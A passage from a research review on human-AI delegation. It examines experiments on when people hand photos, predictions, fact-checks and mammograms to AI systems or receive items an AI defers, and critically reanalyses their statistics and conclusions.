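
Fügener and colleagues argue that people hand over so little because they overrate their own answers, not because they would rather not give their work to an AI. Their main evidence is that delegation more than doubled when they advised workers to delegate every photo they weren't certain about. People with a strong objection to the AI would presumably have ignored the advice.

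This is good evidence against a strong objection, but it doesn't show that misjudgment kept the rate low. The advice was only for workers to act on doubts they already had, and it contained no information about which photos were hard. If they had delegated so little because they felt sure of nearly everything, the advice would have changed very little.

The certainty ratings also show that free-choice workers kept many photos they had doubts about. They were right on 87% of the kept photos they rated 4, the top rating, but on only about 75% to 77% of all the photos they kept, so roughly half of the kept photos must have had lower ratings. Keeping a photo rated 3 may have done no harm, but keeping photos rated 1 or 2 was usually a mistake, because workers were right on only about half of them.

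The low number of handovers and the poor choice of photos therefore seem to have different causes. Many workers had no rule for how much doubt was enough to delegate. A short explanation largely fixed that, but it could not improve their poor sense of which hard photos they would get wrong. In the summary of the first version, Fügener and colleagues blamed both "wrong self-assessment and lack of strategy". The later version emphasizes self-assessment, which fits the poor choice of photos better than it fits the low number of handovers.

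There are also signs of a milder reluctance, as workers under the enforced rule seem to have overstated their certainty to keep photos. The fitted lines imply that their average certainty rating was 3.49, compared with 3.22 in the free-choice group and 3.26 in the group that received the advice. All three groups rated the same photos, so the difference probably comes from the rule. It is about as large as if workers had changed a 3 to a 4 on one photo in four. Even so, Fügener and colleagues conclude that people weren't reluctant to use the AI.

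Workers who received the advice may not have followed it fully either. In the enforced group, the ratings below 4 averaged about 2.5. If the same was true of the advised group, its workers had doubts about roughly half the photos but handed over only a third. They could have followed the advice exactly only if their ratings below 4 averaged about 1.8, which would mean mostly 1s and 2s. This evidence is indirect because the researchers don't report how many photos received each rating.

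These results don't necessarily mean that people dislike AI. Workers in the enforced group labelled every photo before learning whether their answer would count, and someone who has spent half a minute comparing terriers may want to use their own answer. That explanation fits the February 2021 workers less well. They could have used the button to skip the comparison, yet half of them used it once or not at all.

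### Beliefs about the AI

Whether people delegate depends on what they think of the AI as well as of themselves. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI's mistakes on one task make people less willing to give it another task that it does well. They asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants got a useful hint to concentrate on wind and ignore temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves.

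Participants first studied 20 past rounds, which showed the AI's predictions and errors for both crops. They then made ten practice predictions per crop and saw the right answers and the AI's predictions each time. In the ten rounds that counted, they made their own predictions and then decided separately for each crop whether to use the AI's prediction instead. They couldn't see the AI's prediction before deciding. A perfect prediction earned 35 coins, and every point of error cost one coin.

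The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops for some participants, and large errors on one crop for others. The researchers also ran two versions of the experiment, one with small, unpredictable random errors in every round and one with rare but large unpredictable ones. The table shows how often people delegated a crop that the AI predicted as well as possible.

| Crop and version | AI also accurate on the other crop | AI inaccurate on the other crop |
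|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small frequent random errors | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, rare large random errors | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small frequent random errors | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare large random errors | 71% | 82% |

The AI's errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 points in both versions (*p* = .034 and .038). Someone who judged each task on its own would have ignored those errors, since the AI's record on the easy crop was equally good either way. Errors on the easy crop made no clear difference to delegation of the hard crop in one version and increased it in the other (*p* = .015). Erlei and colleagues hadn't expected that increase, and it may be a chance result because it appeared in only one version.

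The first column is better evidence of under-delegation in general. These participants had seen 30 rounds of evidence that the AI was very accurate. Its predictions for the easy crop were off by about 2.5 points on average, and theirs by 8 or 9. They should have delegated every time, but did so only about half the time. They delegated predictions for the hard crop much more often, where their own errors were 12 to 14 points and they were less confident.

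Part of this shortfall looks like reluctance to delegate. In the version with rare large random errors, the AI's failures on the hard crop didn't significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy one, but they still delegated the easy crop less and rated the AI as less trustworthy overall. Their general impression of the AI seems to have affected their choices even where their estimate of its accuracy was reasonable.

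The two tasks were very similar, which may have made it easier to mix up the AI's records on them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), with two of the same researchers, used three tasks that were much less alike. Its 240 participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned day trips, and answered questions about pictures, in random order. Each task had ten items, and people either answered each item themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures, and asked people throughout how likely it was to get the next item right.

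People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, although the AI's performance in one task did not predict its performance in the next.

Within a task, people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who treats a starting belief as if it came from a certain number of past observations. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and gives this belief the weight of four observations. If the AI's next answer is correct, the ideal new belief is

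60 + (100 − 60)/(4 + 1) = 68%

At half that rate, the person would move to only 64%.

These beliefs predicted delegation. In the fitted model, someone with a 50% chance of delegating an item would have about a 59% chance if their belief in the AI were 20 points higher, and about a 42% chance if their confidence in themselves were 20 points higher instead. The paper describes belief in the AI as the stronger influence, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't assign beliefs or confidence at random, so a third factor, such as a general liking for automation, could have raised both belief in the AI and delegation.

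In the photo experiments, workers had less room to misjudge the AI's accuracy, because Fügener and colleagues told them what it was at the start. But reading a figure once in the instructions may not convince people. If workers started with a low opinion of image-recognition software and changed it only slowly, many would have kept photos that they had good reason to hand over, given the stated accuracy.

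### Showing people the right answers

An obvious remedy is to show people how well they are doing, which Fügener and colleagues tried in the early feedback experiment. They varied feedback and the option to delegate independently. After each of the first 50 photos, half of the workers learned whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. Half could delegate during the last 50 photos, for which nobody got feedback. The researchers had divided the photos so that neither people nor the AI would do much better on one set than on the other.

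Feedback made almost no difference. Workers who received it delegated 1.5 percentage points more of the photos (standard error 2.6), and their accuracy was less than one point higher. Feedback didn't make people who worked alone more accurate either.

In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues gave 141 workers more information for longer, showing them their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each of the 100 photos. The researchers made no prediction because they saw reasons for an effect in either direction. Workers who saw the AI outperform them might delegate more. But in a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied on it less, even though it outperformed them.

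Feedback also had almost no effect. The feedback group delegated 12.4% of the photos and the other group 12.0% (*p* = .860), and accuracy was 54.4% compared with 53.4% (*p* = .697). Feedback didn't noticeably improve self-knowledge either. Among the easy photos, people in both groups were more certain the easier the photo was, but among the hard ones their certainty had no clear link to difficulty.

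The results don't rule out a modest effect. In the 2021 experiment, the true changes in delegation and accuracy could each plausibly have been as much as five points in either direction. Since the average delegation rate was only 12%, a five-point increase would have been worthwhile. Many workers in that experiment also barely looked at the photos, so they probably didn't study the feedback either. But carelessness can't explain the result of the early experiment, where workers without the AI scored a normal 71%.

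Opposing effects also can't fully explain why feedback didn't help. In the 2021 experiment, seeing their own mistakes might have encouraged people to delegate while seeing the AI's mistakes discouraged them, so the two effects could have cancelled out. But workers in the early experiment saw only their own results, and delegation still hardly changed.

People may have learned little from the photos because, with only 100 photos and 1,000 possible classes, few classes can have come up often. A worker who finds out that she confused two kinds of terrier learns little about whether she will recognise a beetle in the next photo. She could still learn how often she is wrong overall, but this would help her decide how many photos to delegate, not which ones. Feedback might work better in a job where the same kinds of items recur.

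The 2021 feedback group also provides the best evidence that lack of information isn't the only reason people delegate too little. By the end, a worker with the group's median score had seen 38 photos scored as wrong, while the AI had been wrong on 23. The median worker still handed over just one photo. These workers had enough information to see that the AI was better, but either didn't take it in or preferred not to act on it.

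### Information about the AI and the task

With feedback, people have to find patterns themselves, one item at a time. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people the patterns directly. Their 240 participants judged whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. Non-experts find this difficult, and people in a pre-test were right only 57% of the time.

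The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first got no extra information. The second could open charts about the task, showing, for example, what share of people at each education level earned more than $50,000. The third could open charts about the AI, showing how often it was right for people at each education level. The fourth could open both. Each participant saw twelve cases, rated how well suited they and the AI were to each, and decided whether to delegate it. Participants then judged all twelve cases themselves, so the researchers knew what would have happened without delegation.

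| Information | Change in accuracy compared with no information | Change in cases delegated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | +1.7 points | −0.9 |
| AI only | +2.5 points | +1.0 |
| Task and AI | +7.2 points | +0.7 |

Only the group with both kinds of information was significantly more accurate than the group with none (*p* = .003), and it also did better than the groups with one kind. None of the three groups that got information delegated significantly more or less than the group with none, although people who saw only the AI charts delegated more than those who saw only the task charts.

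Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people with both kinds of information chose better cases to delegate, and the figures support this. Delegating more cases can't explain the whole gain. The extra 0.7 cases out of 12, about 6%, would have added less than 2.5 points even if the AI had been right on all of them and people on only 57%. The researchers think the charts about incomes also made people's own answers more accurate, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the group with only those charts gained just 1.7 points.

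This is probably because deciding whether to delegate involves comparing one's own chances of success with the AI's. The task charts help people judge their own chances and the AI charts help them judge the AI's, so neither is enough alone. People's ratings fit this explanation, since they delegated a case much less often when they considered themselves better suited to it and much more often when they considered the AI better suited. However, they gave these ratings just before each decision, which may have prompted them to make choices that matched.

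Even with both kinds of charts, people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone. The method also requires items with features a chart can show, such as education. For photos, the nearest equivalent might be a table of how often the AI and people each correctly identify dogs, birds and household objects.

In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) gave people general instruction about AI, not tied to particular items, and then had them delegate in an image-classification task. In his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, Pinski (2024) reports that such training improved delegation decisions and, through them, performance. Spitzer and colleagues mostly describe the 2023 experiment as showing an improvement, but in one place they write that people's delegation came to match their own assessments more closely without improving performance. Both accounts could be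 partly right. Training that makes people act on their assessments will help only as far as those assessments are correct, and the delegation rule in the second photo study had the same limit.

Better choices would therefore require better assessments. Fügener and colleagues want universities to teach students to recognise their own strengths and weaknesses, but they also cite research in which training barely improved this ability and experts were sometimes worse at it than beginners.

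*Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper forthcoming in *Information Systems Research*, describes two experiments in which specialists made predictions in their own field for money and could delegate each one to an AI. Some specialists first received an explanation of how the AI generally arrived at its predictions. They became better at judging their own ability to do the task, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively.

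Explanations helped mainly when they showed that the AI reasoned differently from the specialist, which reduced overconfidence. Such an explanation could affect many decisions at once. If a property valuer learns that the AI gives little weight to a feature she has always relied on, she has reason to reconsider every estimate based on it, whereas she might dismiss a single wrong estimate as bad luck.

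## How people perform on the items an AI hands them

When the AI delegates, people only have to do the work they receive, without judging which items they will get wrong. Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87.0% for AI-led delegation by assuming that people would do this work as well as they do alone. In two later experiments, participants labelled photos that an AI had picked out for people, and some participants knew that the AI had picked them.

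### Photos chosen to suit people

Hemmer and colleagues recruited 210 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and analysed the answers of 196 after removing those who failed checks or had missing data. Each earned $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. Participants sorted photos into 16 everyday classes, such as airplane, bear and boat. Visual noise made the photos harder to classify for both people and the AI.

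The photos came from a set of 1,200 that 145 crowd workers had already labelled. The researchers used most of these to train two neural networks and kept 240 for the test. One network classified each photo, and the other predicted whether a person would classify it correctly. In this simple form of learning to defer, a photo went to a person whenever the person's predicted chance of being right was higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer.

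Participants practised on three photos and then labelled 20 more. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Source of the 20 photos | Accuracy | Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | All 240 test photos | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |
| Delegation with notice | Photos the AI delegated | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegation without notice | Photos the AI delegated | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |

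People in the group with notice learned that the AI would decide which photos to label itself and which to pass to them. They also saw five extra photos marked as already labelled by the AI. They weren't told how accurate the AI was. The other two groups shared one set of instructions, which didn't mention delegation.

The AI alone was right on 75.8% of the test photos but only 60% of those it delegated. The researchers calculated the pair's accuracy by combining the accuracy of the group with notice on the delegated photos with the AI's accuracy on the rest. The result was 80.0%, 4.2 points above the AI alone and 12.9 points above people alone. Based on these figures, the AI delegated about 17% of the photos, or about 40 of the 240. As in 2018, the pair's score is a calculation, but this time the human answers came from people who knew that an AI had delegated to them.

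Hemmer and colleagues also report that delegation improved people's own performance by about 17 points. This comparison is confounded because the groups labelled different photos. The AI delegated photos it predicted people would label well, while people working alone got an ordinary mixture. Selecting photos this way would raise people's scores whoever made the selection.

Results from the group without notice confirm this, because that group differed from the people working alone only in its photos and was almost as accurate as the group with notice. By the same arithmetic, people would be right on only about 64% of the photos the AI kept, compared with about 79% for the AI. In their discussion, Hemmer and colleagues also attribute the gains to the changed task and not to people's awareness of delegation.

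Comparing the two groups that received delegated photos is the fair test of whether people work differently when an AI delegates to them. Telling people about the delegation made a difference of 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = .932). If the three groups were about the same size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of three points to a gain of five. Even at those extremes, the accuracy of the human-AI pair would change by less than one point, because the AI delegated so few photos.

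The experiment doesn't show whether people label a photo differently in a batch of delegated photos than in an ordinary mixture. The data should contain part of the answer, because each person working alone saw 20 photos, and on average three or four of them must have been photos the AI would have delegated. Hemmer and colleagues don't report how accurate people were on those photos.

### Self-efficacy and satisfaction

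Hemmer and colleagues expected delegation to raise self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task successfully. They based this on research about managers showing that employees tend to feel more empowered when their boss delegates to them. People with higher self-efficacy also tend to perform better and be more satisfied with their work.

Both groups with delegated photos did report higher self-efficacy. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through self-efficacy and a remainder. For the number of correct photos out of 20 in the group with notice, the split was

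3.44 extra correct photos = 2.97 + (0.75 × 0.62)

The 0.75 is the increase in self-efficacy, and the 0.62 is the number of extra correct photos that went with each additional point of it. Their product, 0.47, is about 14% of the total, so most of the gain in accuracy had nothing to do with self-efficacy. For satisfaction, the split was

0.34 extra points of satisfaction = 0.05 + (0.75 × 0.39)

Here self-efficacy accounts for about 85% of the effect.

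Hemmer and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that self-efficacy caused the improvements in both accuracy and satisfaction. They measured self-efficacy after people had labelled the photos, so the feeling of being capable may have come from getting through 20 fairly easy photos rather than caused people's accuracy. The link between self-efficacy and satisfaction also comes partly from the wording of the questions, because one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their performance. The empowerment that employees feel when a boss trusts them can't explain the gain in self-efficacy, because people who didn't know about the delegation gained just as much.

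Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) added in *Towards Understanding AI Delegation* that delegation can offset the disadvantage of people with low visual processing ability. In the 2023 paper, people rated their own visual ability, based on how easily they do things like rotating an object in their minds. It makes sense that people who struggle with visual tasks would benefit most from easier photos. But the 2024 article has the same team and the same number of participants, so it appears to be a further analysis of the same experiment rather than independent confirmation of the earlier results.

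### Telling people that the AI has deferred

In the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues, the delegated photos were hard for people as well as for the AI. The AI gave each photo a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. A score near 0 meant that the photo was almost certainly empty and a score near 1 that it almost certainly wasn't, so the rule needed two cut-offs:

defer to a person if *θ*₁ ≤ score ≤ *θ*₂

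A program tried many pairs of cut-offs on photos that volunteers had already labelled, to find the pair that gave the highest accuracy at an acceptable rate of deferral. A perfect division of the photos between one volunteer and the AI would have been 99.4% accurate, compared with 97.2% for the AI alone. Deferring more photos would have raised the expected accuracy, but the researchers chose to defer 1% to limit the work for people.

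At that rate, reviewers would look at about 1,000 photos a month instead of 109,000, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take at most three hours instead of 302. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photo, but they also estimate that easy photos take about one second each. If so, looking at every photo would take about 33 hours, and the saving would be about 30 hours rather than 300.

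The AI deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 further photos. It was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. For the experiment, the researchers chose 80 deferred photos so that the AI was right on exactly half. They recruited 198 people through Prolific, explained the task and gave them ten practice photos, on which the AI was right nine times.

Each participant then judged all 80 photos, 20 with both the deferral notice and the AI's guess, 20 with only the notice, 20 with only the guess, and 20 with neither. Different participants saw the same photo with different combinations, so a few easy photos couldn't raise the score for just one combination. This table shows how often people were right. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

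| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its guess. Telling them that it had deferred raised accuracy by 3.0 points averaged over both columns (*p* < .001), and showing them the guess lowered accuracy by 2.4 points averaged over both rows (*p* = .003).

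The guess did harm because people and the AI tended to find the same photos difficult. Without any message, people were right on about 66% of the photos the AI got right and about 51% of those it got wrong. Seeing only the guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Each change amounts to roughly one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, so the larger drop doesn't suggest that people found wrong guesses more convincing. It was larger because more people would otherwise have disagreed with the AI when it was wrong (about 51%) than when it was right (about 34%).

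The balance of the 80 photos also matters. With these two effects, showing the guess breaks even when the AI is right on 63% of the deferred photos:

0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7

The AI was right on 50% of the photos in the experiment but on 57.7% of all the photos it deferred, so in practice showing its guess would have done about 0.7 points of harm instead of 1.8. If it had been right on 70% of them, showing its guess would have helped. The advice to hide the guess therefore depends on how often the AI is right on the photos it defers.

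The benefit of deferring was also small in absolute terms. If participants had done as well on all 1,297 deferred photos as on similar ones in the experiment, they would have been right on about 60% with no message and about 64% with the notice alone, compared with the AI's 57.7%. Out of 150,000 photos, that would mean about 25 more correct answers with no message and about 75 more with the notice.

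These participants were beginners, and people with more practice might find more animals. The official answers may also be less reliable on such photos than on ordinary ones. They come from agreement among volunteers, who sometimes gave one label to three photos taken in quick succession, even if the animal had left the frame by the last one.

### Why notice mattered in only one of the experiments

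In the wildlife study, telling people that the AI had handed them an item raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when the AI's guess was hidden. It made no detectable difference in the later study by Hemmer and colleagues, but that study's results don't rule out a gain of 3.5 points. The wildlife study was better able to detect a small effect because it compared each person's accuracy with and without being told, and used many more photos.

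The notice itself may also have helped people. Bondi and colleagues suggest that it made them expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people spent on each photo. If they are right, the notice should help more when a longer look can reveal something, such as a gazelle on the horizon, than when noise covers the whole photo.

Mixing photos with and without notices may also have produced some of the difference in the wildlife study. The AI had deferred on all 80 photos, but participants didn't know that. They may have assumed that the AI had found the photos without a notice easy, and so looked at them only briefly. The 3.5-point difference would then partly reflect less effort on unmarked photos rather than more effort on marked ones. In the other experiment, people with notice knew that every photo they had to label came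 from the AI, so they had no reason to put less effort into some of them. A study could separate these explanations by giving one group the notice on every photo and another group no notices, and timing their answers.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other photos, other ways of using the AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photos took the same test. The notice helped both, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

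Neither experiment gives much reason to distrust the figure of 87.0% from 2018. The classifier handed over only about 30 of the 100 photos, so if telling people about the delegation had changed their accuracy on those photos by between −3 and +5 points, the combined score would have moved by about 1.5 points at most. People's accuracy on those photos would have had to fall by more than 30 points for the pair to do no better than the AI alone. Knowing about the delegation is very unlikely to have so large an effect. Over weeks of work, though, boredom or poor pay might lower accuracy by more than either experiment could detect in half an hour or less.

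The two studies can't show which direction of delegation works better, because neither included a group of people who chose what to hand over to the AI. Hemmer and colleagues expect that such a group would have done worse, but they base this on the 2018 experiment.

### What it costs the person who receives the items

Someone who receives only the items an AI is unsure about may get less work, but a larger share of it will be hard. In the wildlife example, each deferred photo takes five to ten times as long as an easy one, and beginners get about four in ten deferred photos wrong. In 2018, people also did worse on the photos the classifier handed over than on the rest.

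The higher satisfaction that Hemmer and colleagues measured therefore doesn't apply to systems like these. Their participants received photos that were easier for people than average, and their satisfaction rose along with their confidence that they could do the task. By the same reasoning, regularly receiving photos that people often get wrong could lower both. Hemmer and colleagues point out that some people prefer a challenge, though, and those people may like being rid of the easy cases.

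The person also loses control over what to work on. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Task delegation from AI to humans* by reviewing 19 papers and interviewing 13 experts, including founders of AI companies, data scientists and academics. They used principal–agent theory, which economists developed to explain what goes wrong when one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act on its behalf. In AI-led delegation, the AI is the principal and the person is the agent.

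One of the two problems the theory describes is hidden information, where the principal doesn't know how capable the agent is. To delegate well, an AI needs to know the person's strengths and weaknesses, and some of the experts added that it should also know whether the person is available or already overloaded. A rule based on average accuracy accounts for none of this, so a radiologist at the end of a long shift would receive the same doubtful scans as a rested one.

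When an AI delegates to a person, the person often can't see why. Guggenberger and colleagues found that people are often more willing to follow instructions when they understand the purpose. Several of the experts doubted that the usual remedy, having the AI explain itself, would help. Explanations of complex models are only approximations, many people find them tedious, and two experts thought that very precise ones could put people off. They considered it more useful for people to see the system perform well.

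The other problem is hidden action, where the agent pursues their own interests in ways the principal can't observe. Some of the experts expected workers who feared for their jobs to ignore the AI's instructions or give it false data to make it perform worse. One added that people worry less about the consequences of neglecting a task from an AI than one from a human boss. A worker could also exploit a system like the one Hemmer and colleagues built, which learns from people's past answers, by getting a tiresome kind of item wrong on purpose often enough during training to avoid being given it later.

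The interviews collected expert opinion, so they don't measure how often workers behave this way. The experiments don't either, because their participants had no job to lose and finished within half an hour. But the experts thought people would gladly accept an AI's delegation if they benefited from it. Guggenberger and colleagues give the example of Vara, a company whose software screens mammograms, settles the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a radiologist. According to the 2022 evaluation they cite, this reduced the radiologists' workload and was more accurate than either the AI or a radiologist alone.

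Some of the suggested remedies are questionable. A few of the experts thought it might sometimes be better not to tell people that their instructions come from an AI, or to give them a false sense of control. The two experiments don't support hiding the AI's role. Telling people about it made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction in one experiment and improved accuracy in the other. Hiding it could also conflict with laws that require organisations to disclose automated decisions, which Guggenberger and colleagues discuss.

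*A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) examines how workers try to keep or regain control when they delegate to AI. It includes cases where workers would like to delegate but can't, which it treats as a form of deprivation. A person who receives items from an AI may be in a similar position, because they usually can't hand a photo back, even if they have no idea what it shows.

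Finally, someone has to be responsible for the results. Guggenberger and colleagues note that the law generally holds only people responsible, while in AI-led delegation people may never look at the items the AI keeps. If an employer makes the worker who receives the AI's handovers responsible for everything, she will have good reason to check the items the AI kept too. In the wildlife example, that would mean looking at all 109,000 photos a month again. The more human checking an organisation adds to ensure someone is responsible, the less time it saves by letting the AI delegate.

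## Results from other decision tasks and from language models

Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the 2018 comparison, though the search for replications was limited. A direct replication would have one group choose which items to hand to an AI and another group receive the items that the same AI hands over, then measure the accuracy of each human-AI combination on the same kind of items.

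The closest evidence comes from Fügener and colleagues' January 2021 experiment, which used low-resolution copies of the photos. At the best cut-off, AI-led delegation was about 12 percentage points more accurate than human-led delegation, almost the same gap as in 2018. But the experiment used the same pictures and classifier, so it provides little evidence about other tasks.

Experiments on delegation of any kind are scarce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, notes that few of the 106 experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues involved structured delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an overview of the field, still mainly cites Fügener and colleagues and Hemmer and colleagues as evidence for AI-led delegation. The evidence from other tasks therefore comes from studies that test only one direction of delegation or have a third party assign the work.

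### Fact-checking

The most thorough of these studies concerns fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Participants could search the web, but the AI had no internet access. The researchers calibrated the AI's scores by sorting the statements into 200 groups by raw score and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group, so about 80% of statements with a score of 0.8 were true. This calibration gives a threshold rule a firmer basis here than in 2018.

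In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and could see the AI's score for every one. From their answers, the researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see a score of *x*. An AI answering alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false", so the best rule is

hand over if *V*(*x*) is greater than both *x* and 1 − *x*

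At a score of 0.5, the AI would be right half the time and people 62% of the time, so people should get the statement. At 0.81, people are right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they always agreed with the AI, so the AI should keep it. By this rule, people should get the statements with scores between 0.33 and 0.69.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new people worked under five policies, with eight statements for each. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI working alone. Statements the AI kept count as zero time in the average.

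| Policy | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough scores | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI keeps confident cases, people judge the rest without its score | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
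| AI keeps confident cases, people judge the rest with its score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Both versions of AI-led delegation beat the AI alone, while people who saw the AI's score and had the final say on every statement did slightly worse than it. This resembles the 2018 result, but these people were using the AI's score as advice. No group chose which statements to delegate, so the experiment didn't test human-led delegation.

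The gain over the AI alone was also much smaller than the ten points in 2018. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, in a sample of 5,000 statements, the best rule would delegate 45.5% to people and raise accuracy by 2.3 points. This implies that people were only about five points more accurate than the AI on the statements delegated to them, compared with more than 30 points in 2018.

Much of this comes from the type of question. Even when it is unsure, a calibrated AI is right at least half the time on true-or-false statements, so a person who is right on 64% of them adds little. The image classifier, by contrast, chose among 1,000 classes and was right on fewer than a third of the photos it handed over. Other things being equal, AI-led delegation should therefore help less with yes-or-no tasks, which include many medical and legal decisions.

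The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people work equally well when a rule selects their items. From the first stage, where people judged an ordinary mixture, the researchers predicted 74.8% for delegation without the AI's score, and the result was 74.7%. But people judging everything without AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people.

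Showing people the AI's score on the statements it handed over raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .44). This is unsurprising, because a score near 0.5 contains little information. The simplest arrangement, in which the person and the AI exchange no information about a statement, was therefore about as good as any the researchers tested.

### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

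People who saw the AI's score could have matched its 73.3% by agreeing with it every time. They fell short either because they gave the AI too little weight or because they gave their own information too much. To separate these, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the two sources. In a simplified version of their model, which uses log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false), the result was

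log-odds of final judgement = 0.8 × AI's log-odds + 1.6 × log-odds from own information

If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. Suppose someone's own research suggests a 70% chance that a statement is true and the AI's score is 30%. The two cancel out, so the correct estimate is 50%, but with the estimated weights the person would settle on 66%.

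Overconfidence caused most of the loss in accuracy. The researchers estimate that correcting the weight people put on their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight they put on the AI would add only 0.1. The raw answers are consistent with this, since 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

This supports Fügener and colleagues' explanation that people under-delegate because they overrate their own answers. The support is indirect because these people were weighing a visible score. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way.

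Professionals may behave differently. An earlier study of radiologists, co-authored by two of the same researchers, found weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on the radiologist's own reading. With those weights, a radiologist in the example above would end up at 63%, close to the amateur's answer but for the opposite reason. The amateur would benefit from better self-knowledge, while the radiologist would need to trust the AI more.

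### A stronger fact-checking AI

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. With web access, it was right on 86.4% of the 5,000 statements. The best rule would delegate 13.9% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Having people judge every statement while seeing the AI's score would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

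These figures are predictions that combine the new model's scores with how people responded to GPT-4o's scores. They may overstate the human contribution, because statements that a model with web access can't settle are probably harder for people too. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous official answer. If those 20 are typical, the model was wrong on only about 5% of the statements, and even a perfect partner could have corrected only that 5%.

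### Triage in breast-cancer screening

The largest field trial of an AI directing human work took place in Swedish breast-cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

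| | Two radiologists without AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be chance (*p* = .031), but the difference in the last row could be (*p* = .41). The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

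This is good evidence that an AI can direct scarce human attention in real work without harming results, but weaker evidence about delegation. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never had the final say. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, and the trial can't separate the benefit of this help from that of the triage. The trial also had no group in which radiologists chose which mammograms needed a second reader.

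The triage score also has limits. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in the trial on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists found at screening but to only 45.0% of those found between screenings. Under the trial's rule, the mammograms for more than half of the second group would have had only one reader.

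### Trivia teams that could mute an AI

Expert quiz players seem to have managed an AI partner better than the photo workers did. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Before each round, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool. The 16 AI agents used across the tournaments were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranged in accuracy from 30% to 80%. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and at first knew nothing about their abilities.

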